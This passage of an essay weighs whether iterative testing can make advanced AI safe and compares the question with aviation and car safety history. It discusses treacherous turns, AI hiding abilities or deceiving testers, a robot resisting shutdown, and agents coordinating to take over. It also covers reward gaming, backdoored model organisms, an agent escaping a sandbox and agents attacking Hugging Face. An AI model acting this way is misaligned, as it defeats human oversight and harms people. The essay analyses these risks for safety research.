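Testers could instead trick a system into believing that it could take over, then watch what it does. The supplement replies that a system fooled by this is less capable than the one people need to worry about, and that being told about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. These objections weaken the evidence from a system that passes, but testers would still learn something important if a system tried to use the fake weapon.

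A more basic objection is that no amount of good behaviour could be evidence against a treacherous turn. In the *AI 2027* scenario, as Pinker retells it, the AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before it kills almost everyone. If even that record proves nothing, evidence about a machine's goals has to come from something other than its behaviour, such as how it was trained or what researchers can find inside it.

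Machines should also go through a stage of being bad at deception, when people might catch them. That would make a treacherous turn without warning much less likely, provided developers respond by removing the motive to deceive. If they only train away the clumsy attempts, they may be left with a system that deceives more skillfully.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before any AI could kill everyone if it wanted to, and the time after. Developers have to align a system (make its goals fit what people want) in the first period, and the alignment has to hold in the second. *First critical try* is their term for the moment when it has to hold. In the supplement, they accept that researchers can run many experiments beforehand. But they argue that conditions in every experiment differ from those in the second period, so applying the results depends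 on an untested theory of how AI minds change as they become more powerful.

Newtonian physics shows how even a large body of evidence can be too little to justify relying on a theory in new conditions. In the supplement's thought experiment, aliens offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and will destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have a vast record of successful predictions. But the laws break down close to the speed of light, and the only hints of this were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

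*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* takes its examples from space probes. Engineers built Viking 1, which landed on Mars in the 1970s, to accept software updates by radio so that they could repair it later. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and contact never resumed.

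Controllers lost contact with Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve, built up over eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth could have reproduced those eleven months exactly.

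One reply is that people have already passed a test of this kind. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk critical of Bostrom's book, describes how physicists preparing the first atomic bomb test in 1945 asked whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. The concern was legitimate because fusing two nitrogen nuclei releases a good deal of energy. The physicists calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, and they were right. They could trust the calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

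Yudkowsky and Soares agree that engineers with a strong theory sometimes succeed on the first try, but they deny that AI developers have such a theory. The 1945 example shows that a first critical try can succeed through calculation, which is a different method from the trial and error that Pinker and LeCun recommend. Other researchers who take the danger seriously, including Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, think that much more of what people learn before the critical try will carry over to it.

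### Faults that nobody sees or thinks to look for

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth collects less dramatic ways the test-and-fix loop can fail. He first argues that if people can see the problems and keep revising, humanity probably survives AI anyway, so researchers who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where iteration fails. Someone could accept this advice and still think the loop will probably succeed.

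Wentworth's first example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors but stop their programs from reporting others. The dashboard improves, but customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks RLHF similarly removes the faults that human raters notice and favours the ones they regularly miss, even in a model with no ability to scheme.

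He considers the objection that organisations create such incentives all the time without killing everyone, and answers that twentieth-century organisations lacked the means to wipe out humanity. A more practical response is to check a measure that nobody is paid to improve. For example, the executive could count refund requests, and AI developers can keep some tests out of training. This helps until someone rewards people or models for doing well on the new measure.

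People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works, and the plans spread around the world. The design also makes it easy to build a bomb. Asking the model about this danger would have revealed it, but nobody asked. The user gets a disaster even though the model could identify the danger, because the task was only to design a generator.

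One remedy is to ask the AI for warnings, but people then have to judge those warnings. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder from dung, coal and sulfur. One adviser tells him it will explode, and another tells him the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord does not know enough to tell who is right, and Wentworth notes that trying it means mixing explosives in his own backyard. The lord could, however, light a pinch of the powder. Small experiments can settle some questions that argument can't, as long as the danger appears at a small scale.

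Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of the engine would have found nothing wrong. The damage to people's minds became clear only after decades of large-scale use. Wentworth worries that AI could likewise make people less intelligent or more aggressive over many years, which would also make them worse at noticing the harm.

The example is less one-sided than he suggests. Lead was a known poison long before refiners put it in petrol, so people had reason to ask the right question at the start. Governments also eventually banned leaded petrol, so Pinker could reasonably count it as a successful correction, though the bans came after several generations of children had breathed the fumes.

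The last problem Wentworth raises is that people often do not know what they want. In an example he borrows from Christiano, a campaign that wants a voter named Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects people to rely on proxies for such goals and to correct the proxies until the system becomes too complicated to manage. Police forces, for example, might end up suppressing complaints instead of preventing crime. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

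LeCun observes that societies have been revising their objectives for millennia, which is a fair answer to part of the critics' argument. People do learn what they want by trying things, as when voters live under a law for a few years and then demand its repeal. But this works only if they can judge the results for themselves, and Christiano worries about systems that get better and better at influencing that judgement.

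### Alexander's reply to Pinker

Much of Alexander's October 2026 letter to Pinker concerns how capable AI will become. He notes that Pinker had doubted AI's progress since 2019 and reviews particular forecasts. In 2022, Alexander said larger models would be able to do the simple sums that GPT-3 failed at, Pinker guessed they wouldn't, and GPT-4 later did such sums correctly. In 2023, Pinker observed that models could not work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

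These mistakes matter for testing because testers have to decide what to look for before a new ability appears, and people who underestimate progress will tend to prepare the tests too late. But being wrong about how fast AI improves does not make Pinker wrong about whether its faults are visible, since a system could improve very quickly and still fail in ways that everyone can see.

Psychologists find that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and similar patterns appear in rats and other animals. Alexander argues that AI models follow the same pattern. The models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in these skills. A developer who improves a model's programming may therefore also make it more persuasive, or better at hiding mistakes, without meaning to. Last year's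 test results would then have come from a model with different abilities.

Pinker's view that every intelligent system is good at some things and bad at others is compatible with this, since a general tendency leaves room for large gaps. The gaps make people safer only if the abilities the system lacks are the dangerous ones. Alexander also argues that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. If it doesn't stop there, testers will eventually have to check work they could not have done themselves.

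Alexander is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, whereas *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's view that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. On Alexander's figures, humanity will probably survive, but the risk is far too high to rely on a method that might fail once.

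### Which arguments need a sudden jump

Defenders of testing often answer that AI will improve gradually. This is a good reply to fewer of these arguments than it may seem.

Wiener's warning depends on how fast a machine works and applies however fast the technology improves. Bengio explicitly describes a gradual increase in power. Wentworth mentions a sudden leap in capability as one possible reason the loop could fail but does not consider it among the most robust, and leaded petrol did its harm slowly.

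The off-switch argument and the treacherous turn both depend on a threshold of ability, which a machine can cross with a small improvement. If the coffee robot has a 1% chance of being switched off, it will leave the person alone when an attack has a 1.1% chance of failing, but attack when that chance falls to 0.9%.

Gradual progress can still provide a warning, depending on where the threshold lies. If p, the chance that people switch the robot off, is 50%, interfering becomes worthwhile as soon as the robot has slightly better than even odds of success. Nearly half of such early attempts would fail, and people would find out. If p is 1%, the robot waits until it would succeed about 99 times in 100, so any warning would probably come too late.

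The first critical try does not strictly require a jump either. *Irretrievability* compares it to the German invasion of France in 1940. German battalions crossed the border one after another, but the French could not learn from the first and rebuild their defences before the rest arrived. France fought many small battles but had only one chance to win the war. On this view, the pace of AI development matters only relative to the time people need to understand and repair a failure.

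A sudden jump in capability would still make the problem much harder, because developers would have no slightly weaker system to learn from. Bensinger and colleagues point to the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go is unusually well suited to fast progress, since a program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for events in the outside world. Pinker claims that a machine has to learn about reality at the pace of real events. This is a reason to expect slower progress in medicine or politics, but a weaker one in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer almost at once.

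## The view that test-and-fix can work if its steps are kept small

Some researchers expect to learn a great deal from trial and error, even though they accept that a powerful system with the wrong aims could do permanent harm and doubt that ordinary commercial development will prevent it. They think people can prepare for such a system by studying weaker ones, provided each new system is not too far beyond the last one anybody understood. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI adopted versions of this position and proposed limits on how fast or how far AI development may go.

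### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, complains that Yudkowsky often slides from this claim to the much stronger claim that researchers can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky and Soares have since said plainly that researchers do learn something from experiments, but whether they can learn enough is still disputed.

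Christiano gives two reasons to think the steps might stay small. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence grows, so they don't have to train a weak system and then trust it to behave once it is highly intelligent. Training also rewards impressive work, so a system that hides its abilities while it waits for an opportunity will tend to lose out to one that shows them. By the time a system can do something catastrophic, people will probably have seen others do something slightly less impressive.

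The second reason is only about ability, and a system can show its full ability at programming while hiding what it would do with power. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance too. He argues that the other problems hardly matter unless researchers solve this one, and that once they do, they can go on to study the rest.

Christiano is much less confident about institutions. People usually settle hard technical arguments by seeing what fails, but a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Customers who would abandon an airline whose planes kept crashing may be quite happy with a chatbot whose aims are subtly wrong. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific one less.

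The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that a sip from a new bottle of water is a first critical try, because anyone who discovers a deadly poison by drinking it won't live to use the lesson. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed.

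So having only one try does not by itself make a project hopeless. The worry about AI also depends on the claim that no safe experiment resembles the dangerous situation closely enough. Carlsmith thinks this claim could be true, for example if AI systems work against attempts to learn their motives, but it needs its own argument.

### Keeping any one failure from being decisive

Carlsmith also asks whether the critical try has to happen. He links the critical try to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is roughly an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried.

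In the usual story, a single AI could take over without help. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. This partly solves the problem of the coffee robot, which attacked once its chance of failure fell below its chance of being switched off. If defences improve as fast as the robot does, an attack remains too likely to fail, whether the robot's ability grows in small steps or large ones.

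But the defences may also be AI agents. Stopping a superhuman hacker may take a superhuman security agent, and supervising an assistant that nobody understands may take another agent. The agents might then be able to take over together, even if none could alone. Developers could rely more on tools whose workings people can verify, or cut off the channels agents could use to plan together. Carlsmith considers this an important line of defence for slightly superhuman systems, but expects it to be difficult with much more capable ones.

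Agents might also overwhelm people without coordinating. A war could make many of them see an opportunity at the same time, or one agent's rebellion could prompt others to join. People have a much better chance of containing an escaped agent and repairing related ones if the next escape comes six months later rather than a few days later.

Christiano's critics and defenders can both use this analysis. It shows that a fatal first try is avoidable in principle, but hardest to avoid when there are capable agents throughout the economy, which is what AI companies are trying to build.

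### Systems that help people correct them

Iteration would be easier if the system being corrected cooperated. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people change it or switch it off. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has proposed making corrigibility a system's only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction.

This approach is attractive because an AI's objective might only need to be nearly right. Suppose a system mostly aims to let people correct it but has also picked up some odd preference. It would point out the preference, or at least allow its makers to remove it, and the next version would be slightly better. A robot whose only objective was a clean floor would have no such reason to help its owner find the dirt under the rug.

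Christiano lends this view some support by comparing it to animal breeding. He expects that breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely produce friendly people across the present range of human ability. If the smartest friendly humans then ran the breeding programme carefully at every stage, it might keep working far beyond that range.

However, breeding for friendliness works only if the breeders can recognise it. Training might instead select systems that behave agreeably to protect themselves from further changes. Christiano accepts that, above some level of ability, systems with a wide range of motives would perform well in training. Small steps help a corrigible system improve, but a system that only looks corrigible could equally advance through them. The initial system therefore has to be close enough to corrigible, and testers need some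 way to tell whether it is.

### Releasing models in stages

AI companies' version of learning by small steps is called *iterative deployment*. It grew out of OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. In February the company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

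In a 2025 account of its approach to safety and alignment, OpenAI described this caution as suited to a world where powerful AI arrives in one jump. By then it expected a series of gradually more useful systems. It argued that in this case developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and society has time to adapt. On this view, releasing a system is part of making it safe, because millions of users will find faults that a laboratory misses.

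The doctrine covers what a company can learn after it releases a model, but some failures happen before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. OpenAI has since moved towards setting conditions that developers must meet before they go further, a considerable change from releasing a model and learning from the results.

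### Building faulty models on purpose

Researchers can also create a failure instead of waiting for one. They train a model to have a known fault, keep it inside the laboratory, and try to detect or remove the fault. They call such models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease.

Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write sound code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. A developer who tested it only with 2023 would see sound code. The researchers knew about the trigger, so they could check whether a repair had worked.

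In another Anthropic experiment, four teams examined a model without knowing what hidden objective its trainers had given it. The three teams that could study the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The result gives developers guidance about what access an inspector needs, without their having to learn it from a real failure.

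The method suits Christiano's argument well, since it lets people practise dealing with deception before systems are good at it. Its weakness is that the researchers choose the fault. A model they have taught to respond to a date may be easier or harder to repair than one that learned to deceive because deception was rewarded. Researchers can reduce this difference by training a model on a flawed reward and letting the fault develop, but they still cannot reproduce a fault that only much more capable systems have.

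### Slowing each step

This research may take more time than AI development allows. Constantin reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called for a slowdown. As lead author of the 2016 paper, he had thought designers could often fix a simple system's faults without much harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense as recently as 2023, because models then could not deceive or act in any coherent way. Amodei compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much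 more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His main example of a useful warning is the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. On this view, the incident is the kind of minor failure that defenders of test-and-fix hope for, and developers have less than a year to act on it.

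Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation based on this idea. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model, independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block training or release. After building a significantly more capable model, a company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models.

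Suppose a company needs each new model before it can start on the next. If a generation takes a year, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by about a quarter. If automation cuts the work to one month, the same wait lengthens the cycle to about four months, so the rule causes a larger proportional delay when development is faster. In practice, a company could keep working with its older models during the wait, which would reduce the effect.

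Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates how long the rule would delay automation in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, he projects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

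Anthropic has also taken its own steps, including delaying a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland's model suggests that the six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, because other research continued. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks.

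If these estimates are roughly right, the proposed wait would provide only a fraction of the year or two Amodei hopes for. A regulator could lengthen it, and his other measures might add time. But a fixed wait ends on a set date whether or not anyone has learned to check the new model. It gives testers time to look for faults, though they still need a test that would reveal them.

### Limiting how far each step may go

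OpenAI has proposed a limit that depends on what people can check. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold.

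They suggest measuring capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually followed, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models score lower.

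The idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction is a good guide to progress in general. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works.

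Measuring perplexity has an advantage over counting the computing power used in training, because perplexity also reflects better methods. A company that trains a stronger model with the same number of chips gets a lower perplexity score. But Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which abilities the next range of scores will bring, so a limit that keeps each change in perplexity small doesn't guarantee that the added danger is small.

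Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one eighth. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 8. If the other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although the two predictions are equally good. Scoring models per character would remove this difference, but companies would still have to agree on the text to use.

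Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more basic objections to using loss as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own scores and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and work as an assistant. Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

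OpenAI's own figures support him. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity, so most of the progress between them came from later training. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) finds that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If that carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

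Perplexity is a proxy, so a company under a perplexity limit would have the same incentive as the vacuum cleaner to score well without doing what the rule intended. It would likely get around the limit through reinforcement learning, which is especially problematic because models also learn to exploit a faulty reward at that stage. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, and a combined limit that included tests of the finished model would be harder to evade.

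### Too little, or too much

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks the approach is too weak. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, not one or two, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

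Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also has a personal reason to care about delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His disagreement with Lifland is largely about how hard alignment is. If careful work can solve it in a year or two, a long pause would lead to many deaths for little benefit, but a 90-day wait would make little difference if solving it takes a decade.

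Amodei's plan is based on the hope that, by competing at the frontier, Anthropic can set an example that other companies follow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy also encourages them to race, and that Anthropic's own safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". Small steps would not help much if the company taking them could pass its own tests too easily.

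OpenAI's proposal is open to a similar complaint, because it sets no first limit and does not say who would enforce one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Pachocki names a range of scores at which he expects transformative new abilities. But the proposal cannot constrain companies until they agree on a number and on what they must demonstrate to pass it.

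People who share LeCun's confidence object that compulsory waits delay useful products and add little safety, because AI already develops gradually and companies already fix what goes wrong. Existing law also gives companies a reason to be careful, because they may have to pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants to keep that liability but doesn't think it is enough. A company can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that destroys the courts, and even a smaller disaster could cost more than the company is worth.

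Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Amodei says Anthropic's support for regulation has led people to accuse it of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to their own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable where rules impose fixed costs, because a new competitor may not be able to afford the outside tests and resident evaluators that a large company can easily pay for.

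The waits and limits themselves would put the company with the most capable model at a disadvantage, because it would reach a common limit first and have to stop while its rivals caught up. This explains why OpenAI wants every laboratory to accept the same limits. Incumbents would gain an advantage by deciding what the limit measures and which safeguards count, so there is a strong case for leaving those decisions to an independent body, even if the companies are sincere.

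## How cars, jetliners and missiles were made safe

Cars and airliners kill far fewer people per mile than they did a few generations ago, so Pinker and LeCun are right about the result. How engineers and governments achieved it matters more for AI, because some of their methods worked only under conditions that other machines don't share. In the 1960s, for example, the US Air Force decided that learning about ballistic missiles mainly from accidents was unacceptable.

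### A century of falling death rates

In the early 1920s, about 24 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. The rate was about 5.5 in 1966, when Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which now sets those standards, estimated the rate at 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). The rate has therefore fallen by about 95% in a century, in line with Pinker's figure.

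Recent progress has been much slower. Deaths have fallen in every quarter since the spring of 2022, but this mostly reversed a rise during the pandemic. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives a fatality rate of 1.08 for 2014, slightly lower than for 2025, and a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of both 2014 and 2026. Car makers and regulators had plenty of crash data throughout those years, so a test-and-fix loop can keep running without achieving much.

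NHTSA has estimated that safety equipment in cars and light trucks saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts. It also estimated that this equipment had cut an occupant's risk of death by 56% since the late 1950s. The death rate per mile fell by more than three quarters over roughly the same period, so better vehicles explain much of the improvement. Safer roads, drink-driving laws and faster medical care probably account for much of the rest.

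Seat belts also show that a good repair may need a law requiring people to use it. US rules required belts in new cars from 1968, but in 1983 only about one driver in seven wore one. States began requiring people to wear them in 1984, and about nine in ten people in front seats now wear them.

Air safety has improved even more. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight was about 1 in 350,000 from 1968 to 1977, and about 1 in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization counted 10 fatal accidents among about 37 million scheduled departures in 2024, or one for every 3.7 million flights. A single year's figure means little, since there was only one fatal accident in 2023.

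MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) credits safer flying to better engines, instruments and software, better procedures, and stronger rules on testing, pilot training and air traffic control. These work together, so it is hard to separate their effects. For example, after an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington in 1974, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required airlines to fit a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An investigation, a new instrument, a regulation and new training all helped save lives.

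### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers in May 1952. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up at about 27,000 feet and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline stopped flying Comets while de Havilland modified everything its engineers thought might have caused the crash, from the wings to the turbine blades, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. The engineers didn't suspect that the cabin had worn out. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

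The Naples wreck lay under about 3,300 feet of water, so investigators depended on the one near Elba. They searched with underwater television cameras and had recovered 70% of the aircraft by the end of August. They also put another Comet's cabin in a water tank and repeatedly pumped extra water into the cabin to imitate the rise and fall of its pressure on each flight. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin that failed in the tank would split instead of exploding, and engineers could repair it and continue testing.

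That Comet had made 1,230 pressurised flights before the test. After another 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin failed at the corner of an escape-hatch window. The squarish corners concentrated the stress, and repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal there, a process called *fatigue*. Investigators then built a scale model of the break-up to work out where the missing pieces of the Elba aircraft should have landed. They searched that area and within hours found a section of roof with fatigue marks beside its windows. According to the official findings, reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP*, the Elba aircraft's cabin had failed in the same basic way as the one in the tank.

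De Havilland had tested a cabin for fatigue, and it lasted 16,000 cycles, well beyond the Comet's planned life of 10,000. But to prove the same cabin's strength, the company had previously pumped it up to twice its normal pressure, 50% more than the rules required. Those overloads changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had never had this treatment, so the fatigue test was a misleading guide to how long they would last. The one lost near Elba had made only 1,290 pressurised flights.

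The cause of the Comet crashes was much harder to see than the crashes themselves. One Comet had already broken up in a storm near Calcutta in 1953, killing 43 people, and the official explanation is still the storm. The modifications made after the Elba crash did not address the fault. Investigators could observe the failure well enough to fix it only when they had both the wreckage and a second cabin that they could make fail on the ground.

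The Comet jetliner's crashes killed the people on board, but aviation could recover from them. Grounding the plane stopped the deaths immediately, the engineers who had to find the fault were in no danger from it, and the industry was able to use what they learned.

Early tests did not meet the remaining condition, that tests resemble later use, but later tests did. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not undergone strength tests. De Havilland changed to oval windows, and the Comet returned to airline service four years after its grounding. Other jets also had pressurised metal cabins, so their makers could use the lesson. Boeing designed its 707 so that if one part cracked, others could carry the load. Even so, fatigue and failed bonding tore 18 feet of fuselage from an Aloha Airlines 737 in 1988.

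### Breaking engines on purpose

Engine makers now deliberately cause many failures before an engine carries anyone. To certify a new jet engine in the United States, its maker must run it through a 150-hour endurance test that includes long periods at its limits. In another test, engineers use an explosive charge to release a fan blade while the engine is turning at full speed. The casing must contain the fragments, even if the engine is wrecked.

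Testers also fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, notes in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that testers use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. He adds that experts still argue about what kind of bird to use, how many to fire and at what speed.

These tests can miss an important detail. In April 2018, a cracked fan blade broke off on a Southwest Airlines 737. The impact broke up part of the engine's outer cover, and a piece smashed a window, killing a passenger. Investigators found that the blade had hit the fan case where it did more damage than the certification work had allowed for.

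Airlines therefore keep watching engines in service. Sensors record temperatures, vibration and oil pressure, and mechanics look inside with small cameras. If the readings drift, the airline can remove the engine before it fails, rather than learning of the problem from a crash.

Regulators use the accumulated record to decide what an aircraft may do. For decades, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport. In 1985 the FAA began allowing two hours, and later three, for aircraft with a good enough record. Its guideline was no more than about one engine shutdown in 20,000 hours for the two-hour limit, and one in 50,000 for three hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give AI systems more freedom in much the same way, as the systems prove themselves. But the FAA could do this because many engines of the same type had been flying for years.

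### Why new jetliners are predictable

For a safety-critical system on a jetliner, the FAA expects an average of more than a billion flight hours between failures. No test programme can run long enough to demonstrate this directly, so engineers test components and combine the results. Suppose either of two components can do a job alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail during that period is 1 in 100 million.

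Real failures are often not independent. Birds fly in flocks, so if one engine hits a bird, the other is more likely to hit one too. An exploding engine can also damage the rest of the aircraft. More generally, Downer points out that a test is useful only if it resembles real use in the ways that matter, and that nobody has a complete list of those ways. De Havilland's engineers, for example, did not know that a strength test could change the result of a fatigue test. Such gaps may be tolerable if a machine is allowed to fail once every 10,000 hours, but almost none are tolerable if it is claimed to fail only once every billion hours.

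Predictions of how safe a new jetliner will be have mostly come true, even though by this reasoning nobody should be able to predict it. Downer explains this in the paper, and at greater length in the book *Rational Accidents* (2024), by arguing that regulators don't really rely on the tests. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, check that the changes are small, and expect the new one to do about as well.

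This works only if designs change slowly. Aircraft makers put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised to save fuel. Slow change also keeps investigators' findings useful. Investigators of the Comet learned mostly about the corners of windows in pressurised cabins, and this would have been much less useful if the next generation of aircraft had been airships.

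Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner that broke with the usual design. It needed an unfamiliar wing shape, special alloys and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. It flew for 27 years with one fatal crash, but only 14 aircraft entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights. At the rate the UN agency recorded for 2024, ordinary airliners would have had about a 1% chance of a fatal crash in that many flights. One crash is not enough to give a reliable rate for Concorde, but a perfect record would also have shown very little if the airlines had retired it a month before the crash.

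Downer may underestimate how much innovation aviation can safely absorb. Other researchers have found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as a radical innovation, yet it did not bring a wave of crashes. Analysis can also protect against accidents that nobody has imagined in detail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* gives the example of plugs that fit only the correct socket, which prevent wiring errors regardless of why a mechanic might make them.

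Some evidence also supports Downer. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) reports that accident rates rose on aircraft with electronic controls and computerised cockpits, and that their pilots made different kinds of mistakes. Aviation can adopt new technology safely, but each adoption makes the existing record a less reliable guide.

### A change that escaped the process

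The Boeing 737 first won approval in 1967, and the 737 MAX was its twelfth derivative. The aircraft sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to *Boeing 737 MAX*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, the approval process was more relaxed for existing technology and assumed that new 737s were much like the old ones. The 737's enormous service record included no experience with MCAS on an airliner.

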